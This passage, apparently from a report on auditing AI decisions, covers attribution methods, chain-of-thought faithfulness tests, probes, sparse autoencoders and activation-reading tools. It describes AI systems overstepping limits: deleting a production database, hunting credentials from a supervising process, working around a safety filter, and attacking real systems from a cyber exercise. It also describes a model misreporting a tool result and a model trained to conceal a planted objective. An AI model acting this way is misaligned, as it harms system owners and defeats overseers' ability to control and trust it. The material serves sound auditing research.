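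This can go wrong, as in the invented case of a lender whose model looks only at debt. The model gives an 80% chance of approval to people who owe less than £9,000 and a 20% chance to those who owe more than £11,000, with a steep drop in between. An applicant who owes £10,000 gets 50%. If half the baseline applicants owe less than £9,000 and half owe more than £11,000, their average is also 50%, so her debt scores 50 − 50 = 0. Yet debt is the only thing the model considers, and paying off a little over £1,000 would raise her chance to 80%.

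Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such cases are easy to construct. Take any two behaviours near the applicant's case, such as approval rising with income and approval falling with income. They can build one model with each behaviour so that both receive the same score. No test that relies on the score alone can therefore tell the two behaviours apart reliably for all models, which they express as

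specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it reports its absence when it is not, each measured on the model for which the test does worst. Flipping a coin does as well on these two measures. The theorem covers SHAP and any other method whose scores add up in the same way, as long as the models are about as flexible as an ordinary neural network and the baseline includes people who differ enough from the applicant.

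Real models might do better than this worst case, but even simple ones can cause trouble. Let *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, take a person with *x* = 1, and use a baseline in which *x* averages 0 and *x*² averages 0.6. The score is *f*(1) minus the average of *f*, or (*a* − 1) − 0.6*a* = 0.4*a* − 1. The slope at *x* = 1, which shows the effect of a small increase in *x*, is 2*a* − 1. If *a* = 1, the score is −0.6 and the slope is +1, so the feature appears to lower the output although a small increase in *x* would raise it. The signs conflict whenever *a* lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time if *a* follows a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for models of this type between 25% and 50%.

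They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, and used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would help and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP was close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method beat guessing on images. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly, as the investigator did by swapping the nurse's register page. Anyone who can run the model has little reason to infer the effect of a change from a score.

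### Disagreement, retraining and manipulation

The choice of method can change the explanation. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it favouring approval.

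The researchers then compared six methods. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk of reoffending from seven facts about each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on data about loan applicants described by 20 features, and more still on text. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The nurse's application is text, the kind of data on which the methods agreed least.

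Part of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For the applicant who owes £10,000, SHAP gives debt a score of zero because her chance of approval is average, while LIME would give it a large negative score because approval drops steeply around her. Both scores are correct, but a person who receives only one is unlikely to know what it measures. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of responses amounted to a rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or to not knowing.

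As with counterfactual explanations, an operator could report whichever result it likes best. It could also tamper with the scores. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated to make a biased model look fair, so they can hide what the model relies on. Before accepting scores that the operator computed, an investigator should change the inputs of the recorded model and check that it responds as the scores suggest.

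Retraining causes a further problem when features are correlated. If applicants with high incomes nearly always pay high rents, two training runs may produce models that predict equally well, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on rent. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete at once, and finds that rankings can flip up to 50% of the time. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, the scores of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points had an average correlation of only 0.52.

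SHAP scores can change when a model is retrained. This matters less for explaining a past decision than for general claims about what predicts default, because only one version of the model refused the applicant. *The Attribution Impossibility* accepts that SHAP computes the Shapley values of each model correctly. But a lender that has since retrained its model cannot use the new model's scores to explain the earlier refusal.

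An importance score can describe the model correctly and still confuse the applicant. Suppose that reported income includes travel expenses reimbursed by an employer, and that a separate field lists those expenses. The expenses are unrelated to whether people repay loans, but a good model subtracts them from income, so they get an importance score. Statisticians call such features suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP and several other methods that assign importance to suppressors, and treats this as a defect. It is a defect for someone studying what predicts default, but an investigator asking what the model used would want the explanation to include the expenses.

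### When the explanation is the computation

Scores are easier to interpret when the model is a simple formula. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An investigator can read the weight from the formula and see what changing the feature would do. Suppressors such as the travel expenses still get a score, but the formula shows that the model subtracts them from income. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their theorem because most attribution methods identify these models correctly. FinRegLab (2023), a research group that studies credit, reports that some tools reliably identify the important features even in complex lending models. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns what scores can guarantee for every possible model, because FinRegLab evaluated particular tools.

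An investigator could apply SHAP's formula to the nurse's case without its approximations by dividing the agent's input into three parts, such as the register page, her employment history and everything else. These parts can be included or left out in eight combinations, so running each combination 200 times would provide all the values the formula needs in 1,600 runs. The result would show how much the page contributed to the rejection, but not how the agent interpreted it.

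Developers can also build systems that derive decisions from explicit rules, so that the explanation is a record of the derivation. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents one called VERDICT, which decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the trial's entry criteria into formal conditions, such as a minimum age or a range for a blood test.
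2. It fills in each condition from the patient's record, and marks the value as observed, assumed under a stated policy for missing information, or unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, makes the decision.
4. Another solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.

The solver can reject a patient only for reasons included in the formal conditions. Making the changes from the fourth step in the formal version of the case always reverses the decision.

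This design did not reduce accuracy. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT running on GPT-4.1 agreed with the reference answers 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best system in which the language model decided directly. VERDICT also applied policies for missing information more consistently. When the researchers gave two ordinary systems an explicit policy and applied it to every condition for them, their final decisions still followed it in only 71% to 81% of cases.

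The guarantee covers only the formal version, because the language model can misread the record in the second step. In a test on another 363 pairs, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answers 59 times. The researchers traced 31 of these disagreements to how it filled in missing information and 10 to mistakes in translating the text into formal conditions. The patient records were synthetic, and real hospital files are longer and messier, so translation errors may be more common in practice.

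An agent of this type would have to write down its reading of the nurse's licence before a solver could compare the dates. If the page showed a licence valid until next year and the agent had recorded "31 March", the misreading would be as easy to find as the false fortnightly income in Robodebt. If the page was out of date, the recorded date would match the page but not the live register. Robodebt also shows that software can apply explicit rules perfectly when the rules themselves are wrong. Only part of a hiring decision can be checked this way, because a requirement for "good communication skills" is harder to formalise than a licence date.

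### Reasoning written during the decision

Most language models make decisions without a solver, but many write out their reasoning first. The advantage of this chain of thought over any explanation produced later is that it can influence the decision, because the model chooses each word based on the text so far. But the model can still reach a decision directly from the application and the register page, whatever the reasoning contains.

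Researchers test whether reasoning is faithful by planting hints:

1. They ask the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. They pick out the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the written reasoning for those answers mentions the hint.

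For example, if a model switches to the hinted answer on 60 of 300 questions and mentions the hint in 24 of those cases, its reasoning is faithful by this measure in 24/60 = 40% of cases. Some switches may be due to chance. If the model also switches to the hinted answer on 10 questions when researchers repeat them without a hint, the hint caused only about 50 of the switches, and the rate is closer to 24/50 = 48%.

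How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A test with equal numbers of each would average just under 50%, far from either rate. A company that tested its agent only with harmful hints would get a reassuring result, even though the agent might fail to mention nearly everything else that influenced it.

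*Lie to Me* also reviews a study that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than versions that do not reason at length. The study used only one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer, on a single set of exam questions. It is unclear whether the improvement would extend to hiring, where Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning about the résumés on which those signals had changed its decision.

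If the agent's reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is therefore only weak evidence that the factor had no effect on the decision. If the reasoning about the nurse discusses her licence at length and never mentions a gap in her employment, the gap may still have counted against her.

Hints test whether the reasoning leaves something out. Researchers edit the reasoning to test whether what it does contain affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues, whose work *Lie to Me* also describes, cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it, or paraphrased it, and then looked at the final answer. If the answer stays the same without half the reasoning, that half probably wasn't needed. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the model was relying on the text. A paraphrase shows whether the answer depended on the meaning of the reasoning or on its exact wording.

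An investigator can apply the same test to the nurse's rejection. Suppose the recorded reasoning contains the sentence "Her licence expired on 31 March, so she is not eligible." The investigator re-runs the agent up to that sentence, replaces it with "The page is three weeks old, so she may have renewed since", and lets the agent continue. If the agent now checks the live register or accepts her, the decision depended on the original sentence, which would then meet the definition of a representation. The investigator could read from it what the agent took to be true, and so tell the mistaken agent from the cautious one.

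If the agent still rejects her, the result is harder to interpret. The agent may have decided to reject her before writing anything, since a large model can easily compare two dates without writing out the steps. Or it may have ignored the new sentence because it didn't fit the rest of its text. Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* finds that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together, so an investigator cannot rely on a general score for the model. The test has to be repeated on the nurse's own file, which is possible only if the hospital kept the full reasoning.

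### Reasons given with the decision

A model that decides directly can also give its reasons alongside the result, as the nurse's agent did when it wrote "Reject: licence expired". VERDICT tests such reasons using patients whom a language model has rejected for a trial. It rewrites each patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer apply, then runs the model again. If the reasons were the real ones and the list was complete, the model should accept the patient.

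Across the tested systems, only 26.6% to 65.0% of the rejections reversed. Telling one system to list everything that would have to change raised its reversal rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%. With the same prompt, the rate was 65.0% for GPT-4.1 and 59.5% for the newer GPT-5.

The test itself caused some of the failures. Language models did the rewriting and the checking, and a clinician who reviewed a sample found only about 80% of the rewritten records valid. Even if all the invalid records were among the failures, excluding them would raise the best system's pass rate to no more than 0.65/0.8, or about 81%, and the worst system's to about 33%. The test also cannot distinguish an invented reason from an incomplete list. If the model rejected a patient for her age and kidney function but told her only about her age, the explanation would fail the test even though the stated reason was real.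 Both kinds of explanation are equally unhelpful to patients, who could address every listed reason and still be rejected.

### Asking the system afterwards

An explanation that a model writes after the event cannot have influenced the decision. Such explanations can still be persuasive, as an accident in April 2026 showed. Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

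The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. In his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he called the reply a "written confession" that listed the safety rules the agent had broken. Tom's Guide and Live Science quoted the reply in their headlines, *'I guessed instead of verifying'* and *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* was more sceptical, and pointed out that agents run on the same "obsequious" models as consumer chatbots.

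Parts of the confession are easy to check. The agent's instructions show which rules it had, the hosting company's logs should show the deletion, and a record of the agent's tool calls would show whether it looked up what the storage contained before deleting it. None of these records can confirm that the agent "guessed", because that is a claim about its internal state at the time. The agent may have had no information about whose storage it was, wrongly represented the storage as part of the test environment it was working in, or represented the danger correctly and gone ahead. A model given its rules, a record of the damage and a demand for an explanation could write the same apology in all three cases.

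Published accounts differ on this point. The OECD entry's summary, which was written by software, attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task". According to Live Science, the agent reportedly decided on its own to "fix" a credential problem by deleting the data. The difference matters for prevention because clear labels on the storage would help an agent that had mistaken it for test data, but not one that understood the label and deleted the data anyway. Restricting what the agent's access token could delete would work in either case, and Crane himself stressed systemic failures at two vendors more than the agent's mistake.

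When the hospital asks its agent in June why it rejected the nurse in April, the agent has no memory of that run and can answer only from the file the hospital supplies. If the file contains the page saved on 25 March, the agent will probably write that her licence had expired. If someone has since replaced that page with the current one, which shows a valid licence, the agent may apologise for a misreading, even though it read the original page correctly.

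An investigator can easily test whether the agent's explanations of its decisions are worth anything by giving it the files of several applicants it accepted, telling it that it rejected them, and asking why. If it fluently explains rejections that never happened, the hospital should give its account of the nurse's rejection almost no weight.

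## Reading the system's internal states

When an agent explains in June why it rejected someone in April, it writes a new text. An investigator who has the model's weights and the full transcript can instead recover what the network computed in April. A network's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed. Randomness enters only when the software picks each word, and the transcript already contains those words. Running the transcript through the model once, without sampling, therefore reproduces the original activations.

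Re-running the nurse's application 200 times showed how the agent usually treats it. The recomputed activations are those of the original run that rejected her, even if nobody stored its random numbers.

### Recomputing the activations

The investigator would:

1. Load the version of the model that made the decision, stored at the same numerical precision.
2. Rebuild the exact text the model had processed, including the hospital's instructions, the application, the register page and anything the agent wrote before its decision.
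3. Run this text through the model once and save the vector at each layer and word position.
4. Check that the model gives a high probability to the words the agent originally wrote, since a low one suggests the wrong version or missing text.

Rounding causes small differences here too, but they matter less than in a re-run because they cannot change the words of a finished transcript.

Missing text is more serious. Some suppliers hide the model's written reasoning from their customers, so the hospital's transcript may lack it. In long runs, the software may also replace earlier text with a summary to save space, so the investigator needs the summary the model was using when it acted.

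The choice of position also matters, because an activation reflects only the text up to that point. If the agent wrote "Reject: licence expired", any method applied after the last word would find "expired", because the agent had just written it. The investigator should use the position immediately before "Reject", where the agent made the decision. If the agent reasoned in writing first, the end of the register page is a better position.

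Unlike the object list in Uber's car, the recovered vectors have no labels, so the investigator still needs a way to tell which numbers, if any, represent an expired licence.

### Training a probe

The simplest tool is a probe. For an activation vector *h*, it computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any score into a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and *p* increases as *h* moves further in that direction.

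To train a probe for "licence expired", the investigator writes several hundred applications with register pages whose status is known, runs them through the model and saves the activations. Each example gets a label *y*, which is 1 for an expired licence and 0 for a valid one. The software then adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the average of

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which penalises confident mistakes most. The investigator tests the finished probe on new examples.

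In the illustrative nurse case, the probe gives 0.90 at the point of decision, a score of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If half the training files had expired licences and the probe is well calibrated, the agent's activation on her file is nine times as likely to come from a file with an expired licence as from one with a valid licence. The training labels record whether each licence had expired, not what the agent believed, so 0.90 is not the probability that the agent took her licence to be expired.

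A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. To check for this, researchers use a control task. They randomly assign each expiry date a label, A or B, keep it the same in every file, and train an identical probe to predict it. This probe can succeed only by memorising which date has which label. If the real probe is right 96% of the time on new files and the control probe only 61%, the real probe is probably reading something the model computed. If the control probe is right 94% of the time, this type of probe can learn almost anything, and the real probe's success on licences proves little.

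A good result on the control task does not show what the probe detects. If every expired example has a past date and every valid one a future date, the probe may be detecting past dates. It would then give a high score both to the mistaken agent and to the cautious one that could not confirm the licence. Distinguishing the two requires training files in which the date does not match the status, such as a past date accompanied by a letter confirming renewal, and a separate probe for "status unknown". A high score on the first probe and a low score on the second would suggest that the agent was mistaken rather than cautious. Neither score should change much if the file expresses the same fact in a negated sentence. The truth probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined failed this test.

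### Removing what the probe found

Even a perfect probe shows only what information the system held. The page gives the licence's expiry date as 31 March, so the activations probably reflect that date. But the agent could have represented it accurately and still rejected the nurse for a gap in her employment. To find out whether the agent used the date, the investigator has to change it inside the network and see whether the decision changes.

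Let *u* be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let *m* be the midpoint between the average values of *u* · *h* for expired and valid licences. The investigator replaces each activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h* − *m*)*u*.

This moves the activation to the midpoint *m* along *u* and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. For example, if expired licences average 3 along *u* and valid ones average 1, then *m* is 2, and an activation at 3.4 moves to 2. The investigator finds a direction for each layer and makes the change throughout the network, because later layers could otherwise recompute the status from the register page.

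This step needs new runs, because the question is whether the decision changes. In the illustrative case, removing the direction cuts rejections from 186 to 52 out of 200. The rates are 0.93 and 0.26, so the difference is 0.67, with a 95% interval of

0.67 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07/200 + 0.26 × 0.74/200) = 0.67 ± 0.07.

Replacing the outdated page with the current one left 38 rejections, compared with 52 after neutralising this one direction. Chance could produce a gap of this size, so neutralising the direction did almost as much as correcting the page. This is good evidence that the page affected the decision mostly through what the direction encodes.

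The investigator should rule out two other explanations. First, any large disturbance might make the agent more lenient. If that isn't the cause, removing a random direction should leave the rejection rate near 93%. Second, the direction might encode something broader, such as "there is a problem with this application". To check, the investigator can remove the direction while the agent processes the files of applicants it rejected for lack of experience. If the agent now accepts them too, the probe found a direction for general disapproval.

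If both checks succeed, the evidence supports a full account of the rejection, in which the agent received an outdated page, represented the licence as expired, and rejected her for that reason. The method would be even more valuable if the page had been current and shown a valid licence, because a probe score of 0.90 would then point to a misreading, which cannot be detected from the hospital's log alone.

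However, the midpoint is an artificial state in which the licence is neither expired nor valid, and the model may rarely enter that state when running normally. Mahale makes a similar objection to deleting parts of a system to measure their effect.

### A test on hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks used almost the same intervention on the race and gender gaps they had found in hiring decisions. For each layer, they averaged the activations for two groups of invented applicants, such as those with Black-associated and White-associated names, instead of training a probe. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the resulting vector by how much that number normally varies. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups, at every layer and word position.

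The directions came from short synthetic scenarios and were tested on real résumés, so they could not simply have been fitted to the test material. In the four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gaps in interview rates of up to 11 points fell to under 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 in all of them. Directions derived from names also reduced the gaps when a résumé signalled race only through a college alumni group. This suggests that the models represented race similarly whichever signal revealed it, and it strengthens the evidence that those gaps were due to race and not just to the prestige of the colleges.

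The side effects were mostly small. Average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma-3 model. Setting the direction to zero badly impaired the Gemma-3 models, and some could no longer give valid answers. An investigator who set it to zero in the nurse's agent might mistake damage to the model for a change in its decision.

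This is the closest published counterpart to the nurse's test, but its results are averages over many résumés. An investigator could apply the same change to one recorded application and see whether the decision flips. Karvonen and Marks aimed to make future decisions fairer and did not examine what the models had represented about a particular applicant.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a question. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, of which only a few may be active at once:

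*f* = ReLU(*Ah* + *a*) and *ĥ* = *Df* + *d*.

*A*, *a*, *D* and *d* are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λΣ*f*ᵢ, which penalises both inaccurate rebuilding (the first term) and using many features (the second). A person or another model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines the model's internal features during an episode of misconduct. In a coding session, a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the necessary credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks and data leaks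 became active when the model first inspected the running program, and grew stronger during the memory search. Anthropic concluded that the model represented the actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

Anthropic also used features to screen transcripts from training, flagging a transcript when a feature of interest reached the top 1% of its usual range. Some flags were useless because a feature for deception also responds when the model is reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it, so Anthropic used another model to filter out such cases. Similarly, in the nurse's file, a feature for expired documents could become active just because the page contains the word "expires".

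Readers can also infer too much from a feature's name. In another transcript, the software had failed to give the model a tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The label describes the texts that most activate the feature, and it is unclear what the feature represents in a routine coding task. An active feature also does not have one predictable effect. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened features linked to rule-breaking, the model sometimes became more likely to take a destructive action and sometimes became more cautious.

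A dictionary can also lack the concept an investigator needs. If it has no feature for expired licences, the information may still be in the activations, and a probe could find it.

### Turning activations into text

Newer methods train a language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under investigation, fine-tuned to answer questions about the original's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how the software inserts the activation vectors at reserved positions in the oracle's prompt, alongside a question in ordinary language. An investigator could insert the vectors from the nurse's file and ask, "Does the model take this licence to be expired?"

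Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together:

1. A verbaliser receives one activation *h* and writes a description *z* of it.
2. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing *R*(*z*).
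3. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of |*h* − *R*(*z*)|².

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the verbaliser learns to write informative descriptions. These preserve much of the activation, with the trained systems scoring 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

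However, the formula does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep them readable by first training both copies on summaries written by another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model had processed, and that further training did not make these less frequent. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For example, an NLA describing a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. For the nurse, an investigator should give more weight to a lapsed licence that appears in ten neighbouring descriptions than to an exact expiry date that appears in one.

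These checks are limited because an investigator can compare a claim about the text with the text itself, but has no such reference for a claim about what the model took to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this by editing a description and converting the original and edited versions back into activations. In one test, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's own at a single position. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

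Oracles have an extra weakness because the question suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%, and one oracle, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites researchers who reduced such errors by sampling several answers and keeping only those that largely agree. It also reports that a model's written confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, and that this is true of some oracles too. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) suggests that the training signal may be partly responsible for made-up answers, because it rewards recovering one activation at a time and may miss information that a richer signal would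 capture.

A readout can also miss information that is in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, even though those concepts can be present in the activations they receive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar gap in a safety test where the model often wrote that it suspected a test. Their NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it, partly because they sampled only 50 words from long replies. Even words next to the written suspicion often produced descriptions that did not mention it. If no readout mentions the nurse's licence, that is weak evidence that the agent ignored it.

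The Mythos Preview system card includes a case in which the text readout and the features gave different impressions. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the filter was right, then planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, but the text readout described the workaround as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic concluded that the model represented that it was getting around a check, but not that doing so was wrong. An investigator who had only the features might have concluded that the model was knowingly deceptive.

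### Tracing circuits

In another case, Anthropic used oracles, features and attribution graphs together when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The text readouts suggested a cause, and the researchers confirmed it with a different tool. An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature contributed to a particular output, which traces a path from the input through the network to the answer.

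The case, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, resembles the nurse's. A user asked the model to use a calculation tool for a sum whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The text readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question, and the final answer drew on both numbers, but more strongly on 491. A log would have shown only a tool result followed by a different answer. The readouts also referred to deception, but only at the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict and had not planned to deceive.

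Researchers also look for circuits, small parts of a network that produce a general behaviour. If a company offered a circuit as evidence of how its system works, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether they would. It used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and one well-studied task, completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" with the right name.

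An analyst looking for a circuit has to make seven choices, including how to disable parts of the network, how to measure the effect and how small a circuit to accept. Mahale took the options for each choice from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. A company might put this kind of claim in its EU technical documentation.

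If *n*꜀ of the *N* combinations lead to claim *c*, the share of pairs that disagree is

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

If ten analysts split five against five, for example, *F* is 1 − 40/90, or 56%. In Mahale's experiment, the claim differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour came from many components in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from a few components in the late layers. A regulator could receive either claim from a competent analyst who had followed published practice.

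Part of this disagreement comes from how the claims describe a circuit's size. When Mahale dropped size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the location. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the method does better than chance. The choice of how to measure the effect was the most influential of the seven, but agreeing on one measure still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier research in which circuits changed markedly when researchers only paraphrased the prompts.

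Mahale's study covers one small model and one task, and he does not claim the figure holds for larger models. The study also concerns circuits for a general behaviour, whereas the attribution graph in the 491 case explains one answer. An investigator should still expect a similar problem, because building a graph also involves choices. Mahale's remedy is to list all defensible settings in advance, run the analysis with each and report how many agree. If 95% of the settings led to the same claim about the nurse, that would be much stronger evidence than one graph from an expert hired by the hospital.

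### Auditing a model with a planted objective

These tools are easiest to judge when researchers have planted the right answer themselves. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study listed 52 of these errors, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the model to compare tools.

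An auditing agent, itself a language model, then had to discover the model's odd habits and that the model knew they exploited errors in reward models. In earlier audits of this model, success had depended on access to its training data, but agents with an NLA could succeed without it. A typical successful agent prompted the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found a description of the model's activations that linked the chocolate to known errors in reward models.

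Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the objective behind them. The NLA's success depended on which layer it was trained on. Explanations from an NLA trained on activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. When agents could search only the early training documents, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

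Simpler methods can work as well as reading activations, or better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that the models did not disclose when asked. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under audit. In a small check in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model described a film in fourteen details, three of them false. An oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of them correctly, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

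These comparisons favour prompting for discovering a general habit. Prompting cannot settle the nurse's case, because it produces new answers and cannot recover what the agent represented on 14 April. For a narrow question such as whether a licence had expired, a probe also takes far less computation than a text readout. Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every word of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

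### A real incident

In 2026, Anthropic examined stored transcripts of cybersecurity exercises in which its models had broken into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a fictional company. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that owned it.

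The model repeatedly called the environment a simulation in its written reasoning. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew this claim and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Three kinds of evidence changed its view. When researchers gave separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only 1% of actions. When researchers edited the transcript to make the targets look more obviously real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It abandoned the original upload only when the transcript included an explicit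 statement that the target was live on the public internet.

The third kind came from the activations. The model's text explicitly referred to a simulation in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. Another tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Activations resembling those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences.

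Anthropic reasonably calls this evidence only weakly suggestive. The first difference needs a baseline for how often the same descriptions include "real" when the environment is simulated, and the second difference is small. In a related analysis, descriptions of 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions suggested that it was justifying a decision to continue. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the descriptions might merely summarise the text.

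Anthropic says it still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is reasonable while the tools for reading internal states are immature, but the July mistake came from relying on written reasoning. The tests that used edited versions of the transcript seem the most persuasive part of the assessment because they measured what the model did when the evidence changed.

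An investigator in the nurse's case has an easier question because she can produce hundreds of register pages whose status she knows, then use them to train and test a probe. It is much harder to assemble clean examples of a model that privately doubts its own account of the world.

### Who has the access

Reading internal states requires the weights, the complete transcript and people who know how to use both. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it has the weights and transcript and could give them to a court-appointed expert. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released NLAs for several open models, so the expert would not have to train one.

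If the hospital rents its model, only the supplier has the weights. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by sending them résumés, but they could remove the race and gender directions only from the four open-weight models. Even formal outside investigations may not include access to the weights. Anthropic's agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. A team with transcripts but no weights could reread the model's reasoning but not recompute its activations.

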